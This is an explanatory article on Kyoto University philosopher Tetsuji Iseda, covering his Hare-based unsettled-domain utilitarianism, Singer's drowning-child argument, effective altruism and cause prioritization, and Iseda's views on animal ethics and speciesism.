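# Tetsuji Iseda on utilitarianism, Peter Singer and effective altruism in Japan

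## Who is Tetsuji Iseda, and what is effective altruism?

Tetsuji Iseda (伊勢田哲治) is a Japanese philosopher of science and ethicist, and a professor at Kyoto University. He has written about utilitarianism and the treatment of animals since the 1990s. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act or rule is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. Effective altruism (EA) is the project and movement of using evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most. The best-known thinker who inspired it is Peter Singer, an Australian utilitarian. Iseda was already writing about Singer's books in 1994.

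Iseda has apparently never made effective altruism the subject of a paper or a talk. His Kyoto University staff page, *伊勢田 哲治*, lists his papers, shorter writings, talks and books up to May 2026, and only one title names effective altruism. It is a March 2025 review of a book by Singer and the Buddhist nun Shih Chao-hwei, and the phrase comes from the book's subtitle. Titles are weak evidence of what a work contains, so he could mention the movement in passing elsewhere.

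### Iseda's career and books

Iseda trained first as an ethicist. According to his *Curriculum Vitae of Tetsuji Iseda*, he earned bachelor's (1991) and master's (1993) degrees in philosophy at Kyoto University, specializing in ethics. In 1995 he went to the University of Maryland on a Fulbright scholarship and moved into the history and philosophy of science. Nagoya University hired him in 1999, and in 2001 he finished his dissertation on how the theory of knowledge and the sociology of science could be better reconciled. He returned to Kyoto University in 2008 and became a full professor there in 2022.

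Much of what he has published since is about what separates science from pseudoscience, whether scientific theories describe real things, and how a Bayesian (someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief) should weigh evidence. His research grant, which runs until 2029, lists evidence-based policy making among its keywords. That is close to effective altruism's emphasis on evidence, though none of his titles connects the two.

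Iseda's work on utilitarianism starts in 1994, when he helped translate *Moral Thinking* by the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare into Japanese and published a piece on the first two chapters of Singer's *Practical Ethics*. Hare was a preference utilitarian, meaning he measured well-being by the satisfaction of preferences. In the title of a 1995 talk, Iseda asked whether utilitarianism is a paper tiger in applied ethics. A year later he published an article on how Hare gets from the logic of moral language to preference utilitarianism. He presented his own revision of Hare's view, unsettled-domain utilitarianism, at a conference in Lisbon in 2003 and published it in English in 2008.

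His main books on ethics are these:

| Year | Book | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | *Seimeirinrigaku to Korishugi* (Bioethics and Utilitarianism) | Iseda and Noriaki Katagi were the editors |
| 2008 | *Doubutsu Kara No Rinrigaku Nyuumon* (Introduction to Ethics through Animals) | A textbook that enters ethical theory by way of animals |
| 2012 | *Rinrigaku Tekini Kangaeru* (Thinking in Terms of Ethical Theory) | Ten papers, revised for the volume |
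| 2015 | *Manga de Manabu Dobutsu Rinri* (Learning Animal Ethics through Manga) | Iseda wrote the script and commentary; his own CV has 2013 |
| 2025 | *Rinri Shiko Training* (Training in Ethical Thinking) | From the publisher of his 2005 *Training of Philosophical Thinking* |

The theoretical part of this work draws on Hare throughout. Kanzaki (神崎), in *伊勢田哲治著『倫理学的に考える』*, a 2014 review of the 2012 book, quotes Iseda's explanation from the afterword. Iseda suspects that philosophers stopped discussing Hare because he looked old-fashioned, not because anyone had properly examined and answered his arguments. Iseda had spent about ten years bringing the usable parts back into current debates. Kanzaki is sympathetic to some of this but wonders whether Iseda is just a nostalgic follower of Hare. Iseda also reads utilitarianism's critics, and supervised the 2019 Japanese translation of *Moral Luck*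 by Bernard Williams, one of the sharpest of them.

### Singer's argument from the drowning child

Hare also supervised Singer, who arrived in Oxford as a graduate student in 1969. In his Oxford lecture *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (Singer, 2015), Singer recalls that leading British philosophers of an earlier generation did not think it was their job to tell anyone how to act. A. J. Ayer, for instance, held that moral philosophy only analyses what people are doing when they make moral judgements. Hare thought the point of moral philosophy was to help people decide practical questions better, a view that Singer and Iseda both took from him.

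The most famous result is Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". A small child is drowning in a shallow pond. You can wade in and pull the child out, at the price of an expensive pair of shoes. Nearly everyone thinks that it would be seriously wrong to walk on. Singer's argument for giving runs like this:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
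2. If we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving to aid organizations, and much of what they would otherwise buy is not of comparable moral importance.
4. So they ought to give the money.

Singer uses the pond example to support the rule about sacrifice. That rule explains why walking on would be wrong, and it makes no exception for how far away the child is or how many other people could help. Singer also offered a weaker rule, which requires us to prevent bad things only when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Even under this rule, much ordinary spending on clothes and restaurants is wrong. On this argument, someone who buys the shoes and lets the distant child die has failed in a duty, not merely passed up a chance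 to be generous.

In the 2015 lecture, Singer says that most of us are incoherent because we condemn someone who leaves a child in the pond but not someone who gives nothing to children overseas. He grants that anyone can escape this by dropping a premise, for example by saying that it is fine to leave the child in the pond, but few people will say that. It is more tempting to keep condemning the person at the pond but justify this with a narrower rule, such as a duty to rescue people in front of you. Singer says he has examined several ways to reconcile the two judgments and that none succeeds. Most of the real disagreement is over whether they can be reconciled.

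The premise about aid is factual, and the estimates behind it have changed. When Singer first drew the comparison, the available figures suggested that saving a life cost about as much as the shoes. Charity evaluators have since estimated the cost at several thousand dollars. The sacrifice is therefore larger than he supposed, although for a well-off donor it is still hard to call it comparable to a child's life.

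The philosopher John Arthur attacked the rule itself. He pointed out that you could help others by giving away a kidney or an eye, and argued that it surely matters that the eye is yours and you need it. Singer answers with the story of Chris Croy, a student at a community college in Missouri who read Arthur's objection in an ethics class. Croy reflected that losing a kidney does little harm to one's health, and eventually gave one to a stranger, starting a chain through which four people received kidneys. His case suggests that the kidney was a poor example for Arthur to choose. The eye is a better one, and Croy's willingness to give does not show that anyone else has a duty to.

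### From the essay to a movement

For a long time the essay changed few lives. According to Singer, the psychologist Joshua Greene remembers a Harvard professor telling students that its conclusion clearly couldn't be right, but it was interesting to work out where Singer had gone wrong.

Toby Ord, a graduate student in philosophy at Oxford, calculated that if he became an academic, kept living on roughly his student stipend and gave away the rest, he could prevent about 80,000 people from going blind over his career. In 2009 he founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge 10% of their income, with help from another Oxford student, William MacAskill. MacAskill also set up 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and is named after the length of a working life (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, 40 years). The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011. Singer embraced the movement, and *About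 Me* on his website mentions his influence on it alongside his work on animals.

One member, Ian Ross, earned $400,000 in 2014 and kept $20,000. Singer thinks that people like Ross come close to refuting Williams, who had argued that nobody can step completely outside their own life and judge it from a universal point of view. That conclusion seems hasty. Ross shows that a person can make helping strangers his main project, but Williams could accept this and still ask why somebody with other projects has to drop them.

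Singer argued in 1972 that people should give, and the effective altruism movement mostly added the question of where giving would be most effective. Takeshita and Shimizu (竹下 and 清水, 2024), in *効果的利他主義は道徳的義務なのか?*, a Japanese paper on whether effective altruism is a moral duty, start from MacAskill's two-part definition. The intellectual part is to use evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, provisionally understanding "good" as well-being and counting everyone's equally. The practical part is to use the findings to try to improve the world. MacAskill left out any claim about duty because surveys of the movement suggested that its members did not want one, so his definition differs from Singer's argument that people should give.

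### Why accepting EA does not require being a utilitarian

Many people think effective altruism is utilitarianism under a new name, and the views of its members lend this some support. In a 2019 survey of 1,360 people in the movement, which Takeshita and Shimizu cite, 66.9% were utilitarians and another 11.1% held some other form of consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong. Only 3.2% were deontologists, who believe that some acts are wrong even when they bring about the best result. *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, a critical essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, describes effective altruism as originally an application of consequentialism.

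According to Brian Berkey's *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, joining the movement requires only three beliefs: that people's needs and interests give us strong reasons to help them, that those interests matter equally wherever the people live, and that we should choose between ways of helping based on evidence of what they achieve. Someone can hold all three and also believe in rights. In Berkey's example, you may think that you ought to send your donations wherever they do the most good and also that you ought not to steal from a rich neighbour to have more to send. A utilitarian can object to the theft only because of its effects.

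Berkey adds that Singer's 1972 argument does not depend on consequentialism either, and the premises support this. The rule about sacrifice applies when we can prevent something bad by making a modest sacrifice. It does not cover whether we may kill or lie for a better outcome, and it is compatible with almost any moral theory that includes a duty to help.

Takeshita and Shimizu test this on Kant, who is usually seen as the opposite of a utilitarian. Kant held that we have a duty to promote the happiness of others. If we carry it out impartially and by reasoning, rather than by following our sympathies, we end up choosing much as an effective altruist would. They also show that effective altruism matches consequentialism less closely than it seems to. Utilitarianism includes an answer to how much a person should give, whereas EA as MacAskill defines it only covers how to use whatever amount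 is available. And a good consequentialist at the pond would not stop to gather evidence, since the child would drown in the meantime. Effective altruism suits decisions where research improves the outcome, such as choosing a charity or a career.

So the critics are right about what most members believe, but wrong about what members have to believe. Still, a deontologist in the movement who has set aside money to give will usually choose how to spend it as a utilitarian would, by adding up the benefits of each option and picking the largest total.

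### Cause prioritization

Charity evaluators such as GiveWell compare organizations that do similar things, for instance handing out bednets against malaria. Cause prioritization instead compares whole problems, such as poverty or animal suffering, to decide where extra money or work does the most good. Singer made this kind of comparison in *The logic of effective altruism* (Boston Review, 2015), writing that the money New York's big art museums were spending on extensions would have done more good restoring the sight of people too poor to pay for treatment.

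Effective altruists usually make such comparisons with three criteria. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Neglectedness is how little money and work the problem attracts already. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would remove. 80,000 Hours has written them as a product:

good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

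The terms on the right are scale, tractability and neglectedness, and the percentages cancel.

An invented example shows how they interact. Suppose that disease A causes the loss of 1,000,000 years of healthy life annually and receives $100 million of spending, while disease B causes the loss of 200,000 years and receives $2 million. For either disease, suppose 1% more spending removes 0.1% of the harm. An extra $100,000 raises spending on A by 0.1%, which removes 0.01% of the harm and saves 100 years of healthy life. The same sum raises spending on B by 5%, which removes 0.5% of the harm and saves 1,000 years. The money therefore saves ten times as many years if spent on B, even though B causes only a fifth as much harm as A. If progress on B were ten times harder, the extra money would save the same number of years on either disease.

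In practice the numbers are much less certain than this. A problem may be neglected because able people looked at it and gave up, in which case it may also be less tractable. Scale depends on whose interests count and for how much, and data cannot settle how a year of a hen's life in a cage compares with a year of human blindness. Singer has a principle for such cases, and effective altruists who reject it will rank the causes differently.

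AI risk became an EA cause largely through longtermism, the view that people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Takeshita and Shimizu treat longtermism as an optional view that only some effective altruists accept. If advanced AI could escape human control and destroy civilization, the scale of the loss would include every later generation. The problem also scored very high on neglectedness, since hardly anyone was working on it in the early 2010s.

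## What kind of utilitarianism does Iseda defend?

Iseda wants utilitarian reasoning to decide only the moral questions that existing rules leave open. Where nearly everyone shares a rule and it does not conflict with another, he keeps the rule without asking whether it maximizes well-being. He came to this position by narrowing Hare's more ambitious theory. Hare believed that he could derive utilitarianism from the logic of moral words, and that utilitarian reasoning should then select the rules people live by. Iseda thinks that the derivation has gaps and that Hare should not have extended utilitarian reasoning to the choice of rules.

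### From the word "ought" to preference utilitarianism

Hare wanted an argument that did not rest on moral intuitions, meaning moral judgements that seem right without being derived from a theory. He began instead with what people commit themselves to when they say "ought". Ikeda (池田, 2013) explains in *佐藤岳詩著『R・M・ヘアの道徳哲学』* that Hare gave moral judgements three logical features. They are prescriptive, which means that if you sincerely judge that you ought to do something, you are telling yourself to do it. They are universalizable, so you must judge the same way in every situation with the same features, whichever person in it is you. They are also overriding, which means that you put them ahead of your other values.

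Suppose a man wants to play the trumpet at midnight and his neighbour wants to sleep. Hare's argument would go like this:

1. If the man judges that he ought to play, he must accept that the trumpeter ought to play in any situation just like this one. That includes an imagined situation in which he is the neighbour, lying awake.
2. To judge rationally he needs the facts, and these include what the noise is like for the neighbour.
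3. To know what it is like, he has to represent the neighbour's preference to himself. He thereby acquires an equally strong preference that the noise should stop if he were in the neighbour's place.
4. He now has both preferences himself, so he can weigh them as he would weigh two conflicting wishes of his own. The stronger one wins.
5. If more people are affected, he takes on all their preferences and looks for the judgement that satisfies them best overall.

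If his wish to play has a strength of 3 and the neighbour's wish for quiet has a strength of 5, he cannot conclude that he ought to play. If two friends each want to hear him with a strength of 3, the total on his side is 9, so he can. Hare concludes that someone who reasons this way will reach the same judgement as a careful act utilitarian, who assesses each act by its own consequences (*Moral Thinking*, quoted in Yahata (八幡, 2014), *倫理学における判断力の問題（4）*).

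Iseda (1996), in *Preference Utilitarianism and Universalizability Thesis*, calls the argument forceful but finds two weak points. One is the premise in step 3, that to know another person's experience is to represent that person's preference. Iseda says that Hare does not argue for it sufficiently. It does need an argument, because a doctor may know how badly addicts crave heroin and still prefer that nobody give her any if she became addicted. If so, someone can know about a preference without acquiring a matching one, and the man with the trumpet can understand his neighbour perfectly and still want to play.

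Iseda's other criticism is that someone could accept the premise without accepting preference utilitarianism. In 1996 he described this as a slight gap in the derivation. In the version in his 2012 book, which Yahata quotes, he calls it a logical leap. He also explains there that he examined the derivation because, although philosophers generally regarded it as a complete failure, someone still had to show whether it failed and at which step.

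Ikeda describes a gap of this sort. Someone who gives equal consideration to everyone's preferences must still decide how to weigh them. Hare weighs them by strength, but one could instead weigh them by how good the reasons behind them are. A trumpeter who wants to practise for an audition in the morning might then win against a neighbour whose preference for quiet is stronger. Choosing strength seems to rest on a moral intuition, and Hare was trying to do without those. Earlier critics, including J. L. Mackie and the Japanese philosopher Soshichi Uchii, similarly charged that Hare had smuggled into universalizability the demand to count other people's preferences equally.

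Few people now defend the derivation as a proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, posterity is unlikely to accept that it is logically valid. Sato, whose 2012 book Ikeda was reviewing, tried to defend Hare by arguing that his preference utilitarianism only identifies which judgements are rational, not what is right. According to Eguchi (江口, 2014), in *佐藤岳詩『R. M. ヘアの道徳哲学』*, Iseda reviewed Sato's book harshly, complaining that it ignored how Hare's views had changed and gave too little evidence from the texts. Eguchi agreed with most of these criticisms.

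In the 2012 book, Iseda tries to support universalizability with psychology by linking a slightly modified version of it to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes conflict. Kanzaki, reviewing the book, could not see what this offers a philosopher with no special interest in Hare, except perhaps some support for the idea that moral judgements should be consistent from one situation to another. Even if Iseda is right, the psychology would explain why people want to be consistent but would not fill the gaps in the later steps.

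If Hare's proof had worked, anyone who used the word "ought" and thought clearly would have had to reason as a utilitarian. Without the proof, a Kantian can reject utilitarian reasoning. So in his later work, Iseda recommends utilitarianism for a practical reason instead.

### Hare's two levels

No human being can go through those five steps before every decision. Hare imagined an archangel who could and a "prole" who could not do it at all. Real people fall somewhere between them. His two-level theory therefore says that people should follow learned intuitions in everyday life, such as that lying is wrong (the intuitive level), and use utilitarian reasoning to choose those intuitions and settle conflicts between them (the critical level). Singer named this distinction as one of Hare's three major achievements at a memorial service in 2002, according to the profile *Richard M. Hare*.

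The aim of reasoning at the critical level is to find the set of rules that, once learned, would bring people's actions and characters closest to what they would choose if they could always think like archangels. The same reasoning settles conflicts between good rules.

This gave Hare an answer to the best-known counterexamples to utilitarianism. In a story by Williams, Jim comes upon twenty captives who are about to be shot, and can save nineteen of them by shooting one himself. According to Eguchi, Hare held that Jim, if he thought critically, would conclude that he ought to shoot, though with the greatest revulsion. But Hare could also accept Jim's refusal, because someone under such pressure has good reason to distrust his own calculations and stick to the rule against killing. For Hare, our horror at the shooting comes from an intuition that serves people well in normal life, but it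 is not evidence about what is right in such a strange case.

Hare said that the question of when to stop following the rules and start calculating has no philosophical answer, and that we have to know how far we can trust our own thinking. Yahata finds this far too brief. Modest people will never question the morality they learned, and confident people will be tempted to rewrite it. The same person may also judge well about brain death and badly about abortion.

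Williams's deeper objection was that someone who accepts the theory has to hold two conflicting views of their own values. In daily life they have to regard killing as simply wrong, but they also have to regard that attitude as a useful disposition that people have reason to cultivate. Williams also compared this kind of utilitarianism to colonial government, in which the officials know the real reasons for the rules and everybody else just obeys.

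### What Iseda changes

Iseda also worries that utilitarian reasoning might lead to a rule against killing innocent people that makes an exception when two million people want the victim dead. If each of them would get some satisfaction from the death, the total could outweigh the victim's loss. The rule is universalizable, since it names no one. Hare could reply, probably rightly, that it would be a dangerous rule to teach, but then the protection of innocent people depends on a prediction about the effects of teaching different rules. Kanzaki reports that Iseda sees this instability as part of what makes Hare's utilitarianism unpleasant and thinks it should be avoided.

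Iseda's solution is to stop using the critical level to make new rules. He thinks Hare argued well for using utilitarian reasoning when rules conflict, but said almost nothing about why we could not use the moral rules we already have. Most of the standard criticisms are about making rules, so a utilitarian who stops making them can avoid those criticisms. Iseda published this theory in 2008 as "Unsettled-Domain Utilitarianism: A Revision of Hare's Two-Level Theory for Application", which became chapter 4 of the 2012 book.

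The theory divides moral problems into two domains. The settled domain contains problems that people can handle with existing rules. A rule counts if the great majority of the moral community shares it and it does not conflict with another rule. Accepted ways of resolving common dilemmas also count. For example, Iseda says that killing an innocent person is normally much worse than lying. If someone has to lie to prevent a murder, the answer is already clear without calculation. The unsettled domain contains problems that existing rules alone cannot solve, including some raised by new technology.

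In the unsettled domain, Iseda reasons as Hare did at the critical level. He says that most other theories, especially those based on duty or virtue, do not tell us what to do there, whereas utilitarianism always gives some answer. He states the view more fully in Chapter 8 of the book, which originated in a 2002 paper on ethics and environmental science. Firm intuitions take priority where they exist. Where none has formed, or where intuition settles only part of a problem, we should choose whatever does most for the happiness of the people concerned, but only for the part that is still open. Simple moral rules therefore keep some of their force in the unsettled domain.

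This gives intuitions more authority than Hare gave them, since he let utilitarian reasoning select them. Iseda kept returning to this subject. In January 2007 he published the essay 功利主義系理論と道徳的直観 (Utilitarian Theories and Moral Intuition) in a special issue of the magazine *Sobun* that re-examined utilitarianism.

Yahata, who has taught Hare's theory to trainee teachers, finds the revision easy to accept, partly because of the history of medical ethics. Well-known principles in that field, such as justice and respect for patients' autonomy, came out of committees, political events and historical accidents, not utilitarian calculation. We may be able to say afterwards that they have had good effects, but that is different from choosing them for those effects. If experts did not manage to choose principles that way in medicine, it is hard to believe that parents and teachers could do it for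 the whole of morality.

### A case from genetic testing

To illustrate the theory, suppose a test reveals that a man has a hereditary heart condition. His sister may have it too, and treatment would protect her, but he forbids his doctor to tell her. Like nearly everyone, the doctor accepts one rule that she must keep her patients' secrets and another that she should warn people of serious danger. If people agree on breaking confidentiality when a patient threatens to murder someone, but not on what to do about genetic results, the case is in the unsettled domain.

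The doctor still may not lie to her patient or secretly test a sample of the sister's blood, even if doing so would produce the best result. Whether to tell the sister against her brother's wishes remains an open question.

The doctor decides this by comparing the effects. Suppose that in 100 such families, 50 of the sisters have the condition, and 5 of these would die early without treatment, losing 40 years each. Warning all the sisters then saves 200 years of life. But some people will avoid being tested if they know that doctors tell relatives. Suppose each of them loses 5 years on average. If 40 people stay away, the loss is also 200 years, so the doctor should tell the sister if fewer than 40 would stay away and keep quiet if more would.

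So the theory always gives an answer, but two people who apply it correctly can disagree if they have different estimates of how many patients would stay away. A full calculation would also have to include the brothers' distress and the family quarrels, which are harder to measure than years of life.

### Objections to the revision

Among the criticisms Iseda foresaw is that the line between the domains is unclear. He draws it by asking whether rules already exist for the problem, including rules about which of two rules takes priority, and he denies that moral thinking changes abruptly at the border. Yahata prefers this to Hare's advice to know yourself, because it makes the answer depend on the problem rather than on the thinker's confidence. But Yahata points out that a great deal depends on where the line falls, since a utilitarian who counts most questions as settled will be a traditionalist,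 while one who counts few as settled can be a radical.

Kanzaki is much less satisfied. He thinks Iseda has described three domains, including one where existing rules conflict and one where no rule covers a new situation. Iseda says the critical level may be used to resolve conflicts but not to create rules, so Kanzaki does not see how it can deal with a situation that has no rule. He mentions the obvious answer, which is to compare the available actions directly without making a rule, and notes that it fits the statement in chapter 8. This answer seems good enough, since the doctor could have compared telling and not telling even if there had been no rule about confidentiality.

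He also asks why we should begin with utilitarianism. Iseda wants moral theorists to stop attacking one another and consider how ethical theory as a whole can be useful in practice. He allows that rival theories can help us notice different sides of a problem, but thinks they get in the way when we need to justify a conclusion. He also does not expect them to recommend the same policies. Kanzaki replies that none of this gives a reason to favour utilitarianism in particular. Iseda concedes part of the point. At the end of the chapter, he writes that he is not trying to persuade non-utilitarians to adopt his theory. He would be content if they agreed that it is attractive for justifying conclusions.

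Iseda gave up on defending utilitarianism in the settled domain because its answers there can be so unpleasant. Kanzaki compares his proposal to a compass whose owner admits that it often points the wrong way in districts with a reliable map, but recommends it for districts without one because it always points somewhere. Utilitarianism's answers in the unsettled domain are worth having only if there is some reason to trust the method that produced them.

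Iseda's chapter 8 contains part of a reply. Settled rules still apply inside unsettled problems, so they rule out many of the worst things a utilitarian calculation might recommend, such as the secret blood test. The remaining question is often how the benefits compare with the harms, which matters in nearly every moral theory. But this does not fully answer the objection. Utilitarianism goes wrong about the two million people because it lets many small satisfactions add up to more than one person's life. It adds in the same way when a new technology brings small pleasures to millions and ruins a few lives, and if people have not yet formed a firm intuition about the technology, nothing in the theory will reveal the mistake. Kanzaki is right that Iseda needs more argument here.

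Kanzaki suspects that the real motive is a sense of urgency. Iseda imagines environmental scientists who have to reach a decision now and want ethicists to settle among themselves whether to use utilitarianism or duties. Kanzaki wonders whether any scientist has ever said this to Iseda. During two years on a large environmental research project, Kanzaki found that the scientists' ethical concerns were often sincere and closely tied to the details of particular cases. He also thinks that they already treat duties to the people affected as limits on what they may do to achieve a better total outcome. He admits that his evidence is thin, since he had done only pilot interviews.

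Iseda seems never to have answered the review in print. Kyoto University's list of his writings includes two pieces from 2005 titled as replies to critics, but none that mentions Kanzaki. He and Kanzaki were evidently on good terms, since they edited a book on space ethics together in 2018.

### Utilitarianism in Japanese bioethics

Iseda had already tried to make utilitarianism useful outside philosophy. In 2006 he and Noriaki Katagi edited *Seimeirinrigaku to Korishugi*, a book of ten chapters by eight authors that applies utilitarianism to medicine and the life sciences. Its topics include abortion, embryo research, organ transplants, advance directives, confidentiality and the allocation of medical resources. The book's basic theory is Hare's preference utilitarianism, including his distinction between two levels of moral thinking.

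Nobuo Kurata (2007), reviewing the volume in *イギリス哲学研究*, wrote that people in bioethics had labelled utilitarianism a kind of wicked doctrine and often attacked it without understanding it. When researchers from other fields asked him for a good book on the subject, he could suggest hardly anything. He called this volume groundbreaking and praised it for being readable.

Even so, Kurata had many complaints. The book leaves out clinical trials, triage and risk-benefit analysis, some of the areas where utilitarian reasoning is strongest. He thought the book did too little to show why bioethics needs utilitarianism, apart from the chapter on medical resources by the physician Atsushi Asai. He also objected to Iseda's suggestion that nearly all utilitarians are act utilitarians, and named Tom Beauchamp, a leading bioethicist, as a rule utilitarian (someone who judges acts by rules and the rules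 by their consequences).

Kurata also disliked it when people presented one answer as the utilitarian one and another as that of utilitarianism's opponents. Utilitarians often disagree among themselves because they have different information or estimate the chances of success differently. Opponents of research on human embryonic stem cells argue from the sanctity of life, but they also point to the low success rate and enormous cost, which are utilitarian considerations. Disagreement among utilitarians is also a problem for Iseda's later theory. He recommends utilitarianism for unsettled problems because it always produces an answer, but people know least about the consequences of new technologies, so utilitarians are likely to produce several answers about them.

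Finally, Kurata thought the book neglected the purpose of utilitarianism, which was to examine common moral beliefs critically, and which had shown its power by helping to justify abortion, euthanasia and the use of brain death under certain conditions. In the 2012 book, Iseda anticipated and tried to answer the objection that his revision gives up utilitarianism as a tool for improving society. His definition leaves room for argument about abortion or brain death wherever no rule has the support of a great majority. It is much harder to use against a practice that nearly everyone accepts, such as eating meat, which Singer opposes on utilitarian grounds. A reformer who accepted Iseda's theory would first have to show that the accepted rule conflicts with another rule that people share.

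## How does Iseda assess Singer's arguments about animals?

Most people think it is wrong to make an animal suffer without good reason, and most of them also eat meat from factory farms. Singer argues that eating this meat is inconsistent with that belief. Iseda has been discussing this argument since at least 2000. In a textbook for teenagers he suggests that there may be no good grounds for treating humans as special, but he does not accept Singer's conclusions. He would like to build an animal ethics on the Japanese custom of holding memorial rites for the animals people kill.

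### From equal interests to speciesism

Singer starts from equal consideration of interests, the principle that similar interests count equally, whoever has them. He thinks a being has interests if it can feel pain or pleasure, as Woonyong Kim (金, 2025) explains in *直観と道徳的判断に対するピーター・シンガーの立場とその補完*, a Hokkaido University thesis on Singer and moral intuition. The principle does not require us to treat every being the same. A slap that makes a baby cry hardly bothers a horse, so slapping the baby is worse. But in Singer's view, hitting the horse hard enough to cause the same pain is just as bad, if the two cases are otherwise alike.

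Someone who disagrees because the horse is only a horse is guilty of speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. The British activist Richard Ryder coined the word and Singer made it well known. The argument goes like this:

1. The same pain matters equally whichever human feels it. Racists and sexists go wrong by denying this.
2. Species is no better than race or sex as a reason for counting the same pain less.
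3. So anyone who puts humans first has to name something else that humans have and animals lack, such as language or the ability to reason.
4. Some humans lack these abilities too, including babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities, and some animals have mental capacities at least as great as theirs.
5. We must therefore either give those humans' interests less weight or give the animals' interests more.

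Singer wants us to give animals' pain more weight, but his position on killing also gives some human lives less. Takashi Ikeda (池田, 2017) writes in *反種差別主義 VS 種の合理的配慮* that Singer's position implies that killing a human with a severe cognitive disability from birth is no worse than killing some of the higher animals, if the human's mental capacities are no greater than theirs. Many people who agree with Singer about pain reject this. The comparison shows that our attitudes are inconsistent, but it does not establish which of them we should change. Somebody who is certain that all human lives matter equally could conclude that mental capacity was the wrong thing to compare.

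You can object to factory farms without going this far. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and ethics* (1998) starts from the principle, shared by virtually everyone, that it is wrong to cause suffering without sufficient justification. Applied consistently, this principle seems to lead to vegetarianism, or at least to avoiding factory-farmed meat. This argument suits Iseda's theory better than Singer's argument does, because it relies on a rule that people already have.

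### The six options in Iseda's manga textbook

In 2001 Iseda published a survey of the debate over animal liberation. According to its subtitle in Kyoto University's list of his papers, the survey concentrates on the opponents' arguments. He published a textbook on ethics and animals in 2008, but he came closest to judging Singer's arguments in the 2015 manga textbook.

The manga's hero, Rintaro, is a high school student who sets up as an animal detective with a classmate. Their clients' cases involve pet training, the killing of unwanted pets, cosmetics testing, factory farming, zoos and whaling. Iseda adds a lecture to each chapter. Koji Asano (浅野, 2016), a philosopher at the Toyota Technological Institute, reviewed the book in the journal *応用倫理* and called it surprisingly good, even moving.

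In the last chapter Rintaro announces that there is no basis for treating only humans as special, and that human rights and human dignity are made-up conventions. Not everyone in the story is persuaded. In the lecture that follows, Iseda lists what we could say about animals if we accept human rights, and adds a way of doing without rights altogether:

1. Insist without explanation that only humans have rights.
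2. Name a feature that gives humans their rights and argue that no other animal has it.
3. Name a feature that animals lack, such as language, and accept that some humans have no rights either.
4. Give equivalent rights to the animals that share the relevant feature.
5. Give animals rights of a lower rank than human rights.
6. Drop the idea of rights and rely on utilitarianism.

None of these is comfortable. The first is plain speciesism. The second is hard to defend against Singer's comparison, because it is hard to find a feature that every human and no animal has. The third avoids this problem by taking rights away from some people. The fourth would put an end to meat, animal experiments, pets and zoos. The fifth still needs a reason for the lower rank. Singer belongs under the sixth, since he is a utilitarian and does not speak of animal rights, as Asano points out in *反動物実験論*, an essay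 against animal experiments. But Iseda does not trust utilitarian reasoning where firm rules already exist.

After comparing the options, Iseda writes that Rintaro's answer may not be far wrong. Asano thinks this could mean that Iseda sees no foundation for human rights. He adds that this view would not necessarily be dangerous, since Iseda would presumably accept human rights as an established convention and deny only that people have them by nature.

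That reading fits unsettled-domain utilitarianism well, because settled rules get their authority from being widely shared. Nobody has to derive them from a feature that all humans have, which greatly weakens Singer's demand for such a feature.

However, a follower of Singer can fairly reply that rules putting white people above black people and men above women were once conventions too, and as Kim observes, people took them for granted. If human priority rests only on convention, Iseda needs a way to distinguish it from those rules. He could say that the victims of racist rules belonged to the moral community and never agreed to the rules. But a test based on agreement will always exclude hens, because they can't agree or disagree with anything.

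### Asano's objection from animal welfare

Asano's main criticism is that Iseda examines only one of two arguments for animal rights. Iseda asks whether the reasons for human rights extend to animals, but not whether animal welfare, which he seems to accept, also leads to animal rights. Supporters of animal welfare try to reduce the suffering of animals while people continue to use them.

One of their principles is that experimenters should choose the methods that cause the least pain. Asano reasons that if 5 units of pain are better than 10, and 1 is better than 2, then 0 must be better than 1. The "five freedoms", a well-known list of what animals in human care should have, include the freedom to express normal behaviour but not freedom from death. Asano thinks that anyone who grants the first has to grant the second, since a dead animal can't behave normally. He also says that death is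 the greatest harm to an animal's welfare, just as killing a person is a more serious crime than injuring one.

The point about pain is not enough for Iseda's argument, because killing an animal painlessly also reduces its pain to zero. The point about death is stronger. If a pig would have had another five good years, killing it deprives it of those years, and someone who cares about its welfare can't ignore that. But this makes killing a harm, not a violation of rights. A utilitarian can count the lost years and still allow a medical experiment that does more good than harm, whereas a right not to be killed would rule the experiment out. So Iseda can avoid animal rights, but only if he weighs an animal's death against whatever people gain from it, and that alone would make much of the meat people eat hard to justify.

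Asano later wrote his own introduction to animal ethics. Iseda discussed it in *Is A Vegetarian Philosopher's Introduction to Animal Ethics a Good Introduction?* (2021), which Asano's institute published.

### Could animal liberation become a moral intuition?

Because Iseda leaves shared rules in place, people's intuitions about animals, and whether those intuitions can change, matter a great deal to his theory. In a 2008 talk and a 2009 paper he asked whether animal liberation can become a new moral intuition. In a list of his work on the early animal protection movement, Iseda includes the paper in a project to construct a Japanese animal ethics from historical documents. Other papers from the project cover the Meiji era (1868–1912). Drawing on English-language newspapers, he argues that "foreign pressure" gave rise to Japan's first animal protection movement during that era. In November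 2008 he also gave a talk in Sapporo on why the Japanese do not take animal rights seriously.

Under his theory, the answer to the 2009 question would make a large practical difference. If nearly everyone came to feel that killing animals for food is wrong, that would settle the matter, however much pleasure people get from eating meat. If only a third of the population felt this way, there might be no shared rule left, and utilitarian reasoning would apply instead. The theory therefore implies that campaigners can achieve more by changing how people feel than philosophers can by improving the argument.

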